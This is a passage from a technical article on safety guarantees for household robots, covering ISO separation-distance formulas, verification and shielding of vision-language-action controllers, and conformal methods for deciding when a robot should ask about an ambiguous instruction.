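| Robot commands with new places and objects | 80.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Formula structures absent from training | 66.3% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 95.4% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The rover's results are high partly because its designers listed in advance every kind of command it accepts. Schön and colleagues express this dependence as a product. If *c* is the probability that the translator is able to express what the user means, and *a* is the probability that it then chooses correctly, then

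accuracy = *c* × *a* ≤ *c*.

In the first test, the translator could express 674 of 678 intended formulas, so *c* ≈ 0.994 and *a* ≈ 0.80. In a kitchen, *c* could be much lower. If the designers never thought of requests such as "the way you did it yesterday", using a better language model with the same questions would not help. Schön and colleagues also leave STL to future work, so their translator would not produce the numerical limits that distinguish the two users at the table.

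This definition of accuracy assumes that each user already has a formula in mind and that the translator only has to recover it. That assumption is fair for "never enter parking lot 2" but less fair for "hand it to me gently", because the speaker has probably never thought of a speed in metres per second.

### Learning limits from examples and choices

For such requests, a robot can learn the numbers from what people do or prefer. In *specification mining*, a program extracts a specification from documents, recordings or examples. Tumova and colleagues cite several methods that learn formulas or their thresholds from demonstrations, sometimes with examples of both good and bad behaviour.

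Suppose the frail user accepts handovers with top speeds of 0.11, 0.13 and 0.14 m/s and objects to ones at 0.18 and 0.22 m/s. Any limit between 0.14 and 0.18 m/s fits her responses, and the program has to choose one. Speed might also be the wrong quantity to limit. If the two faster handovers also passed closer to her face, "stay 0.4 m from her face" could fit the same five examples. A few more handovers, chosen to separate speed from distance, would help decide between these explanations.

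Asking people to compare options avoids some of this guesswork. Gupte and colleagues (2023), in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, interactively tuned the speed, location and effort of handovers with 30 non-expert users. The method resembles an eye test, where the patient judges which lens is better without needing to know its strength. Even a single setting can be hard to choose without such trials. Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025) noted that it was still unclear how quickly people want a robot to react in a handover, and tested five reaction times with 20 participants.

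Preference learning partly satisfies both sides of the dispute, because the requirement comes from the person during use, as Kwok and colleagues want, and becomes a number that an engineer can check. But that number reflects what she preferred in the trials, and her preference may change as she gets used to the robot.

### Who checks what the robot has learned

A translated or learned specification needs validation, and the user is the obvious person to do it. Bayat and colleagues translate each formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it before the robot acts. This is sensible but may miss subtle mistakes. For example, ¬G epoxy, the faulty formula for keeping a robot off an epoxy floor, would translate back to roughly "it is not the case that the robot is always on the epoxy floor". Many people would approve this without noticing that it still lets the robot drive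 across the floor. Bayat and colleagues leave it to future work to assess how translation errors and user validation affect the resulting controllers.

Some researchers instead attach a statistical guarantee to the translation. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), for example, uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Such a guarantee still requires a correct answer for comparison, and only the user can supply one for a newly learned preference.

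Examples may be easier to judge than sentences. The 2025 benchmark includes sample sequences of events for validating its formulas. A household robot could similarly show the user a short animation of something the formula allows and another of something it forbids, then ask whether she agrees. For the epoxy formula, a clip of the robot driving across the floor would immediately reveal the mistake.

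A user can confirm that she wants the cup on her left, but she may not know how much force a gripper can safely apply to her fingers, so an engineer with the relevant data should validate safety limits.

Writing requirements down does not resolve conflicts between people. Suppose the woman at the table wants her cup within three seconds, and her husband wants the robot's hand to stay below 0.15 m/s. If the hand starts 0.60 m away, it needs more than four seconds at that speed, so no movement satisfies them both. A synthesis program can report the conflict, and an engineer could give one wish more weight in the formula, but somebody still has to choose the weight.

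Goals that people discover during a task are a more direct challenge to writing specifications in advance. Formal methods can partly accommodate these goals. In the system by Bayat and colleagues, the user can interrupt the robot and give it a new requirement, and the software then synthesizes a new controller. Changing goals are therefore a good argument against fixing every requirement before delivery, but a much weaker argument against writing requirements down at all.

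A maker can also prepare for some of these changes. Before delivery, engineers could prove that the robot's hand never exceeds the speed limit stored in its settings, for any limit up to 0.25 m/s. The household could then lower the limit to 0.15 m/s without a new proof. This works only for preferences that the maker thought to make adjustable. If the woman discovers in the second week that she hates the robot reaching across her plate, and there is no setting for that, the robot will keep doing it, while still meeting its specification, until someone adds one.

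## Whether guarantees survive noisy sensors and learned controllers

Even after a household agrees that the robot's arm must keep clear of people and an engineer writes down the limits, the robot still has to measure where the people are, and its measurements are always slightly wrong. The Care-O-bot proofs assumed that every sensor was right, but a guarantee about a real room has to account for the errors. Engineers have a well-established way to do this when each error has a known maximum. It is much harder when a neural network interprets the camera image or chooses the action.

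### Adding a margin for error

In factories, engineers can let a robot arm work beside people without a fence if sensors track how close the people are and the arm stops in time. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published in 2016, calls the limit the *protective separation distance*. It is the "shortest permissible distance" between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. The formula adds six terms:

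S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

In the invented example below, an arm moves at 0.5 m/s towards a person who walks at 1.6 m/s, a speed engineers often assume. The control system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 s.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
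| S_s | How far the arm moves while braking | ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Largest error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Largest error in the robot's own position | 0.01 m |

The total is

0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 1.075 m.

If a cheaper sensor can be wrong about the person's position by 0.30 m instead of 0.10 m, the distance grows by 0.20 m to 1.275 m. The guarantee is as strong as before, but people have less usable space. If the arm is treated as a single point, the area they must stay out of while it moves grows from about 3.6 to 5.1 square metres.

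Delay can add even more to the required distance. A camera system that needs an extra 0.2 s to detect someone adds (1.6 + 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.42 m, mostly because the person keeps walking. Halving the arm's speed and braking time reduces the distance to about 0.75 m, and three quarters of that reduction comes from the person having less time to approach. ISO allows the distance to vary during operation, so a robot can slow down as someone comes closer.

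In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross explain the formula and its inputs for engineers who install external sensors to watch the workspace. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of the 2016 specification and puts the separation distance in Annex L, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. Both documents are for industrial robots, so they don't cover the kitchen robot, although ISO noted in 2016 that the safety principles could be useful for other robots.

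### Errors without a known maximum

The formula works only if someone can state the largest possible error. Suppose the error in the person's position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The person will be more than 0.10 m closer than measured in about 1 reading out of 44. With 10 independent readings a second, this happens every four or five seconds. The error exceeds a margin of 0.30 m about once in three years of continuous operation.

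Real errors rarely follow such a neat curve. Glare can push a long run of readings in the same direction. The camera software may also fail to detect a person at all, and then no value of Z_d can compensate because there is no measured position to correct. A second sensor of a different kind can help, as can a rule that the robot must stop when data are missing.

Software can also mislabel an object. If it labels a drinking glass as a plastic cup, the robot may handle the glass dangerously even if it locates it to the millimetre. Conformal prediction can limit how often a set of candidate labels omits the right one, but only in scenes similar to those engineers used to calibrate it.

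### Why nobody can verify a whole VLA

Even with perfect images, engineers can't yet prove how a vision-language-action model (VLA) will behave. To verify a neural network, they specify a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. A program then tries to find an input in the set that produces a forbidden output, or to prove that none exists.

This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) notes that existing tools can handle only networks far smaller than a VLA. Camera images also make verification harder because, as Zheng and colleagues noted, a specification can't use individual pixels. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists certified robustness for a robot's whole course of action as an open problem.

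### Verifying only the part that chooses the action

FEARL, a framework by Corsi and colleagues, gets around this by dividing the controller in two. A large model receives the instruction and, in most versions, an image, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small neural network. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner, and it alone chooses the action. In one version, the large model is SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf VLA with about 256 million parameters, and the small network has roughly 2,000.

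Because the numbers from the large model have fixed limits, the verifier can take all of them into account, including any that result from a misread image or a misunderstood instruction. Consider an invented network that receives one distance reading *s*, in metres, and one number *z* from the large model. It drives forward when

2*s* + 0.3*z* − 0.5 > 0.

The robot must not drive forward when *s* is 0.2 m or less. In the worst case, *z* = 1, and the network drives forward whenever *s* is above 0.1 m. The verifier can therefore certify that the robot never drives forward at readings of 0.1 m or less, whatever the large model does. Between 0.1 and 0.2 m, the robot might break the rule for some values of *z*.

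While the robot runs, a shield checks its actions only when the inputs are outside the certified region. It replaces any action that would break a rule.

Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL in three simulated settings: a simple two-dimensional playground, an indoor space for the wheeled Stretch 2 robot, and an outdoor space for a four-legged robot. The indoor rules used distances measured by 11 laser rays spread across the half-circle in front of the robot. They forbade the robot to drive forward if the middle rays measured 0.2 m or less, or to turn towards an obstacle that close on either side. The rules in the other two settings were about staying away from boundaries. The arrows in the table run from results without a shield to results with one.

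| Simulated setting | Certified volume | Success rate | Violation rate | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

The certified volume is the share of the small network's input space where the verifier found that the network obeys the rules. Computing it took from 23 seconds to about 55 minutes, but engineers only have to do this once per trained network.

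The shield prevented every violation, but it lowered the SmolVLA version's success rate by 11.9 percentage points, more than four times the original violation rate. For that version, it replaced only about one action in 90, but a run could last up to 500 steps, so even rare replacements could affect many runs. A safe replacement may also be a poor choice for the task, as Corsi and colleagues acknowledge of shields in general.

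They then put an indoor controller on a physical Stretch 2 in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of 18 runs and never collided. Without it, the robot reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. Runs that would have ended in collisions seem to have failed harmlessly with the shield, although 18 runs are too few to show that collisions are rare.

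The physical test was also easier in one respect than a kitchen would be, because the large model processed only the instruction. An external tracking system supplied the robot's position, and the controller received no camera images. In one failed run, the tracker gave the wrong position. The robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles, because the shield used only the laser scanner.

### How strong the FEARL guarantee is

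FEARL's verification is weaker than the model checking of Care-O-bot, which covered every state in the model. FEARL's verifier divides the input space into boxes and tests a sample of points in each. Corsi and colleagues configured it so that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume violates a rule. For the physical robot, they sampled fewer points to keep the calculation manageable, which lowered the confidence to 97.6%.

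A small share of the volume can still account for a large share of the robot's time. Corsi and colleagues prove that the shielded robot's rate of violations per step is at most

*ρ* × *d* × *V*,

where *ρ* is the permitted error of 0.005 and *V* is the certified volume. The factor *d* measures how unevenly the robot visits the input space, and equals 1 if it visits every part equally often. For the SmolVLA version, *V* = 0.912, so with *d* = 1 the limit is about 0.0046 violations per step, or about two in a run of 500 steps. Robots usually spend most of their time in a small part of the input space. If *d* were 100, the limit would be 0.46, or almost one violation every two steps. The zero violations in simulation are therefore better evidence of safety than this bound.

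For rules as simple as the indoor ones, engineers could get a stricter guarantee by having the shield check every action. No action that breaks a rule would get through, and comparing a few distances with 0.2 m takes almost no time. Offline verification would still help predict how much the shield might interfere. Corsi and colleagues want to avoid constant checking because it can become too slow for robots with continuous movements and many constraints.

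A designer would also need to give this robot a way to stop. It can only turn left, turn right or drive forward, and if obstacles are within 0.2 m on both sides, the rules forbid all three.

Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect shield would depend on properly calibrated safety sensors and on rules that refer to something those sensors measure.

The first condition is demanding for the physical robot. Its software reduces noise by averaging each distance over the last three to five scans, taken at about ten a second. Suppose a hand appears 0.15 m away, where the nearest surface used to be 1.5 m away. After four new scans, the five-scan average is still (4 × 0.15 + 1.5) / 5 = 0.42 m, and it falls below 0.2 m only after the fifth. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.8 m in that half second. The rules suit walls and furniture much better than people, and unlike the ISO formula,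 they have no term for human movement.

When a ray returns no valid reading, for instance because the beam reflected off a shiny surface, the software enters the maximum range of 3.0 m, which the controller treats as free space. A robot could therefore drive into a mirrored cupboard door without the software detecting a rule violation. Entering zero instead would be safer, but the robot would then stop for many obstacles that don't exist. The sensor can also miss thin objects such as chair legs, because neighbouring rays are about 6 cm apart at a distance of 0.2 m.

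The second condition excludes many rules that matter in a home. Corsi and colleagues give the example that a robot should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. Engineers can't state this rule in terms of laser distances, because the distances don't show whether an object is a cup or made of glass. The large model also still chooses between the blue cup and the white one, and FEARL doesn't guarantee that it will choose correctly. FEARL leaves this largest model unverified, which fits Kwok and colleagues' doubts about relying entirely on verified learned models.

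### A constraint layer that relies on cameras

Some safety systems use cameras to identify what the robot has to avoid. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added such a system, called AEGIS, to an existing VLA without retraining it:

1. A vision-language model looks at the instruction and an image, and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, such as a red milk carton.
2. A detector finds the object in the image, and depth cameras measure points on its surface.
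3. The system fits the smallest possible ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around those points. Another ellipsoid surrounds the robot's gripper.
4. If the VLA's next movement would bring the gripper close to the object too fast, AEGIS changes the movement as little as possible to prevent this.

The last step uses a *control barrier function*, a quantity that stays positive as long as the system is safe. Here it is the distance *h* between the two ellipsoids, and AEGIS requires that

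d*h*/d*t* ≥ −10*h*.

The gripper may therefore approach at no more than 0.5 m/s when it is 5 cm away and 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm away, and it may not come any closer once the distance is zero.

Suppose the cameras place the milk carton 3 cm too far away. When the gripper touches the real carton, AEGIS still calculates a distance of 3 cm and allows a speed of 0.3 m/s. If the error never exceeded 3 cm, an engineer could allow for it by enlarging the carton's ellipsoid by 3 cm, which would serve the same purpose as Z_d in the ISO formula. AEGIS has no such margin. It also discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre to remove stray measurements, which can make the ellipsoid smaller than the object.

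Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if it starts at a safe distance, the system has identified the right obstacle, and each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. They tested AEGIS in 1,600 episodes across 32 simulated scenarios, with everyday objects near the target or in the robot's path.

| Permitted gripper movement | System | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
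|---|---|---|---|
| Without rotation | VLA alone | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Without rotation | VLA with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| With rotation | VLA alone | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| With rotation | VLA with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

AEGIS made collisions far less common, but they still occurred in 22% to 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to misidentified obstacles, wrong positions and ellipsoids that were too small, all of which violate the proof's assumptions. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit something.

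Unlike FEARL's shield, AEGIS raised the average success rate. Without AEGIS, the VLA often knocked over an obstacle, which could then hide the object it was supposed to pick up. But on the longest tasks with rotation, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that a detour can take the robot into positions rare in the VLA's training data, where it may behave erratically and fail to recover.

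### A learned check without a proof

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a second trained model, rather than a proof, to check a VLA's actions before the robot carries them out. This model receives the instruction, the image, the robot's state and the next five movements, and estimates whether those movements are valid. If its confidence is too low, the VLA generates another set.

On a test set of about 100,000 such proposals, Pre-VLA let through 2.0% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. The labels "valid" and "invalid" came from scores that combined another neural network's estimates of how promising each situation was with penalties for movements that led to failure. The low error rates therefore mean that Pre-VLA usually agreed with those scores, which may not match a person's judgement of what is dangerous.

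In four groups of simulated tasks, Pre-VLA raised the average success rate from 30.79% to 37.62%. Choosing at random among several proposals brought no consistent improvement, so the gain came from how Pre-VLA assessed the proposals. Sun and colleagues did not count collisions separately in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about safety.

Pre-VLA would also be a poor final safeguard. If it rejects five proposals in a row, the robot carries out the rejected proposal with the best predicted score. This keeps the robot moving, but a shield that protects people would have to stop it or switch to an action known to be safe. Each Pre-VLA check takes 183.9 milliseconds on average, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.29 m in that time. AEGIS corrects a movement in only 0.356 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to locate the obstacle.

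The three systems offer different kinds of assurance:

| System | What it checks | Basis for the assurance | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEARL | Rules about distances or the robot's position | Statistical verification of a small network, and a shield | Accurate safety sensors |
| AEGIS | Distance from the gripper to one obstacle | Mathematical proof | Correct identification and measurement of the obstacle |
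| Pre-VLA | Estimated quality of the next five movements | Test results | Training data that resemble the situations the robot meets |

### What an engineer can guarantee in the kitchen

An engineer can give the strongest guarantees about the robot's own movements. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's speed, and glare does not affect them. If the measured speed of the hand is never wrong by more than 0.01 m/s, the engineer can set the controller's limit at 0.24 m/s, and the hand will stay below 0.25 m/s whatever the VLA outputs.

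She can also guarantee a minimum distance from people and objects that the distance sensors detect. The margin has to cover measurement errors, delays and human movement, and the guarantee no longer holds if the sensors miss someone. Using two sensors that work on different principles makes a miss less likely, but she would have to test how often they fail together.

An engineer can't yet guarantee that a robot will obey a rule that depends on recognising objects, such as keeping glass cups away from the edge of the table. The best she can do is combine a proof with a measurement. If the robot provably obeys the rule whenever its camera software recognises the glass and the edge, and the software does so in 98% of test scenes, she can claim that the robot obeys the rule in at least about 98% of similar scenes. In a badly lit kitchen with unfamiliar glasses, the figure could be much lower.

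Sometimes a different sensor makes a stronger guarantee possible. A robot relying on a camera may misjudge whether a person has taken hold of a cup, whereas a force sensor in its wrist measures the pull directly. The force sensor can miss a gentle pull, as it did with some volunteers taking objects from BERT 2, but then the robot keeps hold of the cup and the person only has to pull harder.

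## What a robot should do with an ambiguous instruction

A robot's sensors cannot measure which cup a person means when she asks for one. When a request fits several objects or actions, the robot can guess, look for more clues, ask or refuse. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) guess, and *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) attributes to their rigid "Listen-and-Act" design their failures on requests such as "give me the mug" when there are several mugs.

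A VLA may even act without using the request. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested VLAs with wrong or empty instructions in simulated tasks. When the scene made the task fairly obvious, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 91.0% of attempts with the right instruction and 31.6% with an empty one. When the scene left the task open, its success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8%. A robot can therefore do well on the first kind of task without understanding much of what people tell it.

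### Four kinds of ambiguity

The right response depends on what is unclear.

| What is unclear | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The object | "Hand me the cup", with two cups on the table | Look for clues such as pointing, then ask |
| The manner | "Add the sauce", which the robot could pour quickly or slowly | Follow common practice, and ask if a mistake would spoil the dish |
| A preference | "Pour the coffee into a mug", with a glass mug and a ceramic one | Ask, and remember the answer |
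| Whether to act at all | "Put the bowl in the microwave", when the only bowl is metal | Refuse and explain why |

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version. It sorts the instructions by the knowledge a robot needs to resolve them. In 42% of the pairs, the answer depends on the person's preference, so the robot should always ask. In another 42.5%, common sense should be enough. For example, a robot making a salad should wash the vegetables without asking unless told otherwise, because people leave out what they expect a listener to know.

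The remaining 15.5% concern safety, for example which plate can go in the microwave. Ivanova and colleagues expect the robot to work out most of these answers too, but they find an unnecessary question more acceptable when it is about safety.

A robot should sometimes refuse a request even when it understands it. Suppose a person asks a robot to put a bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot can choose the plastic one without asking. If the person then says that she meant the metal one, her request is clear, but the robot should still refuse. The robot therefore has to apply its safety rules after it has interpreted the request.

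### Clues from gesture, gaze and context

People rarely rely on words alone. Kwok and colleagues base part of their case for common ground on their own group's studies of gesture and gaze. M2GESTIC (2020) found that weighting pointing gestures by distance can make ambiguous instructions much clearer. A 2021 study found that a person's gaze helps predict which object she is referring to and what she will do next. COSM2IC (2022) prioritizes either the gesture or the sentence, depending on the context. Their position paper summarizes these results without giving figures.

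In *Ges3ViG*, a later study from the same group, Mane, Sen and colleagues (2025) started with 3D scans of real rooms and added a human figure pointing at the target object. A language model then wrote a new description of the object, phrased as someone might while pointing at it. They trained a model to locate the figure and combine its gesture with the words. This model was about 30% more accurate than earlier models that used pointing, and about 9% more accurate than models that used only language.

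Mane and colleagues turned each figure's arm away from the target by up to 9 degrees, because people don't point exactly. At a distance of 1 metre, a 9-degree error shifts the pointed-at spot by about 16 cm, which is enough to move it from one cup to the next. So pointing can narrow the choice to one end of the table without showing which cup the person wants. *GVT3D* (2026), a follow-up, criticizes earlier methods for treating the gesture as an exact line from shoulder to fingertip.

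A person's earlier actions can also help the robot work out what she means. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) gives the example of someone who takes fruit from the refrigerator, puts it on the counter and says, "Can you hand me that one on the table please?" She wants the knife because she is about to slice the fruit, but the robot couldn't tell that from her words alone.

Wan and colleagues turned this kind of situation into 10,000 text-only episodes, in scenes that typically contain more than 200 movable objects. A program chooses a household goal for a simulated person and plans her actions. It stops her partway through and generates her request to the robot, balancing clarity against brevity. The robot has seen her actions but doesn't know her goal. Every learned system that Wan and colleagues tested succeeded in fewer than 20% of new episodes. These were small models trained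 by trial and error or from recorded examples, so the result is weak evidence of how current language models would perform.

Neither study shows how much the clues would help a robot with a real person, because the gestures and requests were artificial, but both support trying the available clues before asking. *Take That for Me* (2025) describes a robot that first tries to identify what the person means by "that" and asks a question only if it fails. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that responds to "I'm thirsty" by exploring its surroundings to find out which cups and drinks are available.

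### Calculating when to ask

If the clues leave two plausible cups, the robot needs a rule for when to ask. Asking only when the language model is less than 90% sure may be unreliable, because language models are often overconfident and may be right less than nine times out of ten when they are "90% sure".

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoided this problem with a system called KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction:

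1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the request, and proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system records the probability it gives to each.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

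Engineers set the threshold with calibration cases, which are past requests where they know what the person meant. Each case's error score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct reading.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the engineers accept a 10% error rate. They sort the error scores from lowest to highest and select the one at position

⌈(19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10)⌉ = 18,

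where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 18th smallest score is 0.72, the robot keeps every reading with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

For example, a person says "hand me the cup", and the model gives cup A a probability of 0.48, cup B 0.41 and neither 0.11. Both cups pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the probabilities had been 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only cup A would have passed, and the robot would have handed it over without asking.

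The guarantee depends on the new request coming from the same kind of situation as the 19 calibration cases. If it does, its error score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions when all 20 scores are sorted. The score therefore has at least an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, and whenever it is, the correct reading passes the threshold.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help on 86% of requests, up from 67%.

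For a task with several steps, the system uses the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo comes with a formal guarantee about what the user meant. The guarantee is closest to a bounded claim, since it applies only to situations like the calibration cases. It doesn't fit well with the idea of reliability as conformity to a specification, because nobody has written down which cup is correct. It doesn't fit Kwok and colleagues' view well either. They would agree that only the person can say which cup she wanted, but engineers choose KnowNo's error rate before she speaks, and an inspector can check it afterwards.

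The guarantee is also an average, so a robot can meet it while nearly always misunderstanding some people. Suppose 92 out of 100 people who say "the cup" mean the nearest one, and 8 mean the one they used last. If the model always gives the nearest cup a probability of 0.95, the robot will hand it over without asking. It will be right 92% of the time, which meets the 90% target, but it will misread the other eight people every time. The guarantee is little use to an owner who is one of those eight.

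The errors can also be concentrated in the cases where the robot doesn't ask. Suppose it asks about 60 of 100 requests and always includes the right reading among the choices. It acts on the other 40 without asking and gets 10 wrong. Overall, the right reading is among those it keeps 90% of the time, but the robot is right only 75% of the time when it acts without asking. A buyer should therefore ask for both figures.

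One remedy is to calibrate the robot on the people who will use it. Ren and colleagues envisage a robot that collects examples in the user's home while the user tells it what she meant. However, labeling 400 single-step examples took the researchers about an hour and a half, and few households would put up with that.

Nineteen examples would take only minutes, but the guarantee would be much weaker for any one household. The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 examples that the engineers might have collected. About 1 set in 12 would produce a threshold that keeps the right reading less than 80% of the time. With 19 examples, an engineer could promise with 99% confidence only that the threshold would keep the right reading about 70% of the time, compared with about 86% with 400. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made the threshold stricter, so that their target held with 99% confidence.

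### Success rates and help rates

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. A mobile robot in an office kitchen put away or threw out objects, with a target of 85%. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks for help and with a simpler method, which adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a chosen level.

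| Task | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |
| Office kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
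| Office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans while asking fewer questions than the simpler method. In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of the tasks because its arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the arm succeeds and the text description of the scene is accurate.

The robot still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. The kitchen figure partly reflects the test, since 170 of the 300 tasks in that dataset were deliberately ambiguous. A robot in daily use might receive a larger share of clear requests.

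A robot's success rate means little unless we also know how often it asks for help, because a robot that always asks can be right every time. In *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025), a study of robots that have to recognise rooms, a method that never asked for help succeeded about 12% of the time, and one that always asked succeeded 100%.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to produce fewer sets with more than one option. In simulated grid worlds with a target of 95%, the robot needed help on 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. The success rate was 98.7% in both cases. The reduction in help varied with the target. At 85%, the help rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, but at 96% it fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%.

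The instructions in these tests were clear, for example "put the yellow ball next to the red key". The robot asked because its model was uncertain whether to turn left or go forward. A person can easily say which cup she wants, but would soon tire of giving directions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions research that separates ambiguity in a request from difficulty in planning. This distinction matters to users because only questions about ambiguity require information that they alone have.

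In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) also consider whether the robot can physically do what the person wants. Their system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, and conformal prediction determines which options remain from the ten movements and "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

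The system also has the model list what the person might have intended before it judges the movements. One instruction was to put a block in the hole on the side of "my dominant hand". If all ten movements led to the right-hand hole, a model that skipped this step might approve them. The list can include the possibility that the person is left-handed, in which case none of the movements would be correct.

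Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 cases and tested it on a real robot arm with 40 instructions per task, half of them ambiguous. On the ambiguous ones, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a similar system without calibration. That is about three more successes in 20 trials, so the size of the gain is uncertain. When the arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, people guided it 6% of the time on average, compared with 10% when they decided when to step in.

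In surgery, a system may do better to flag its uncertainty than to guess. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) reports a test on 60 ambiguous requests. The system filled in the missing information correctly in 35, failed in 9 and flagged 16 as uncertain. It was therefore right in 80% of the cases it did not flag, which would still be too low for a robot to act without a surgeon's confirmation.

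### Whether robots recognise ambiguity

A robot can interpret instructions correctly often enough to meet its target and still ask for clarification at the wrong times. Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on the AmbiK dataset and found that the robot typically asked either always or never. None of the methods reliably distinguished an ambiguous instruction from the clear version of it. Simply prompting the model to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" was often more accurate than the conformal methods. The tests used GPT-4 and other language models from 2024 or earlier, and they presented scenes as lists of objects without images.

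More recently, *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) also reported that robots answering questions about their surroundings fail to recognise when a question is ambiguous or lacks information. Larger models, better prompts and extra training helped only superficially, because the models relied on the wording of the question and not on what they saw. This is a serious weakness in a kitchen, where "the cup" is ambiguous only if there is more than one cup.

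Newer language models don't always ask for clarification more often than older ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on placing pieces according to a partner's instructions. With images, GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 in 16.7% and GPT-5.5 in 6.2%. All three asked more often when their estimates were spread over more possibilities, but this tendency was too weak to trigger questions reliably.

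These percentages don't show which model behaved best, because some questions are unnecessary. An assistant that always asked would question 100% of vague instructions, but it would also question every clear one. *CLEAT* (2026), a study of text-based assistants, therefore measures both how often an assistant asks about vague instructions and how often it correctly judges whether to ask, across vague and clear instructions. One assistant scored 85.6% on the first measure and 83.95% on the second. Other assistants that asked questions at similar rates differed considerably in how well they chose when to ask.

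Better questions seem to help people get what they want. In the user study for *CLARA* (2026), a system that asked targeted questions about vague requests produced images closer to what users intended. The researchers have not yet tested the system on a working robot.

### The cost of asking

Each clarifying question interrupts someone. Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which clarifications made up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of conversation in which one person instructs another. A household robot that asked for clarification on two thirds of requests would probably be tiresome, even if its owner could answer each question in a few words.

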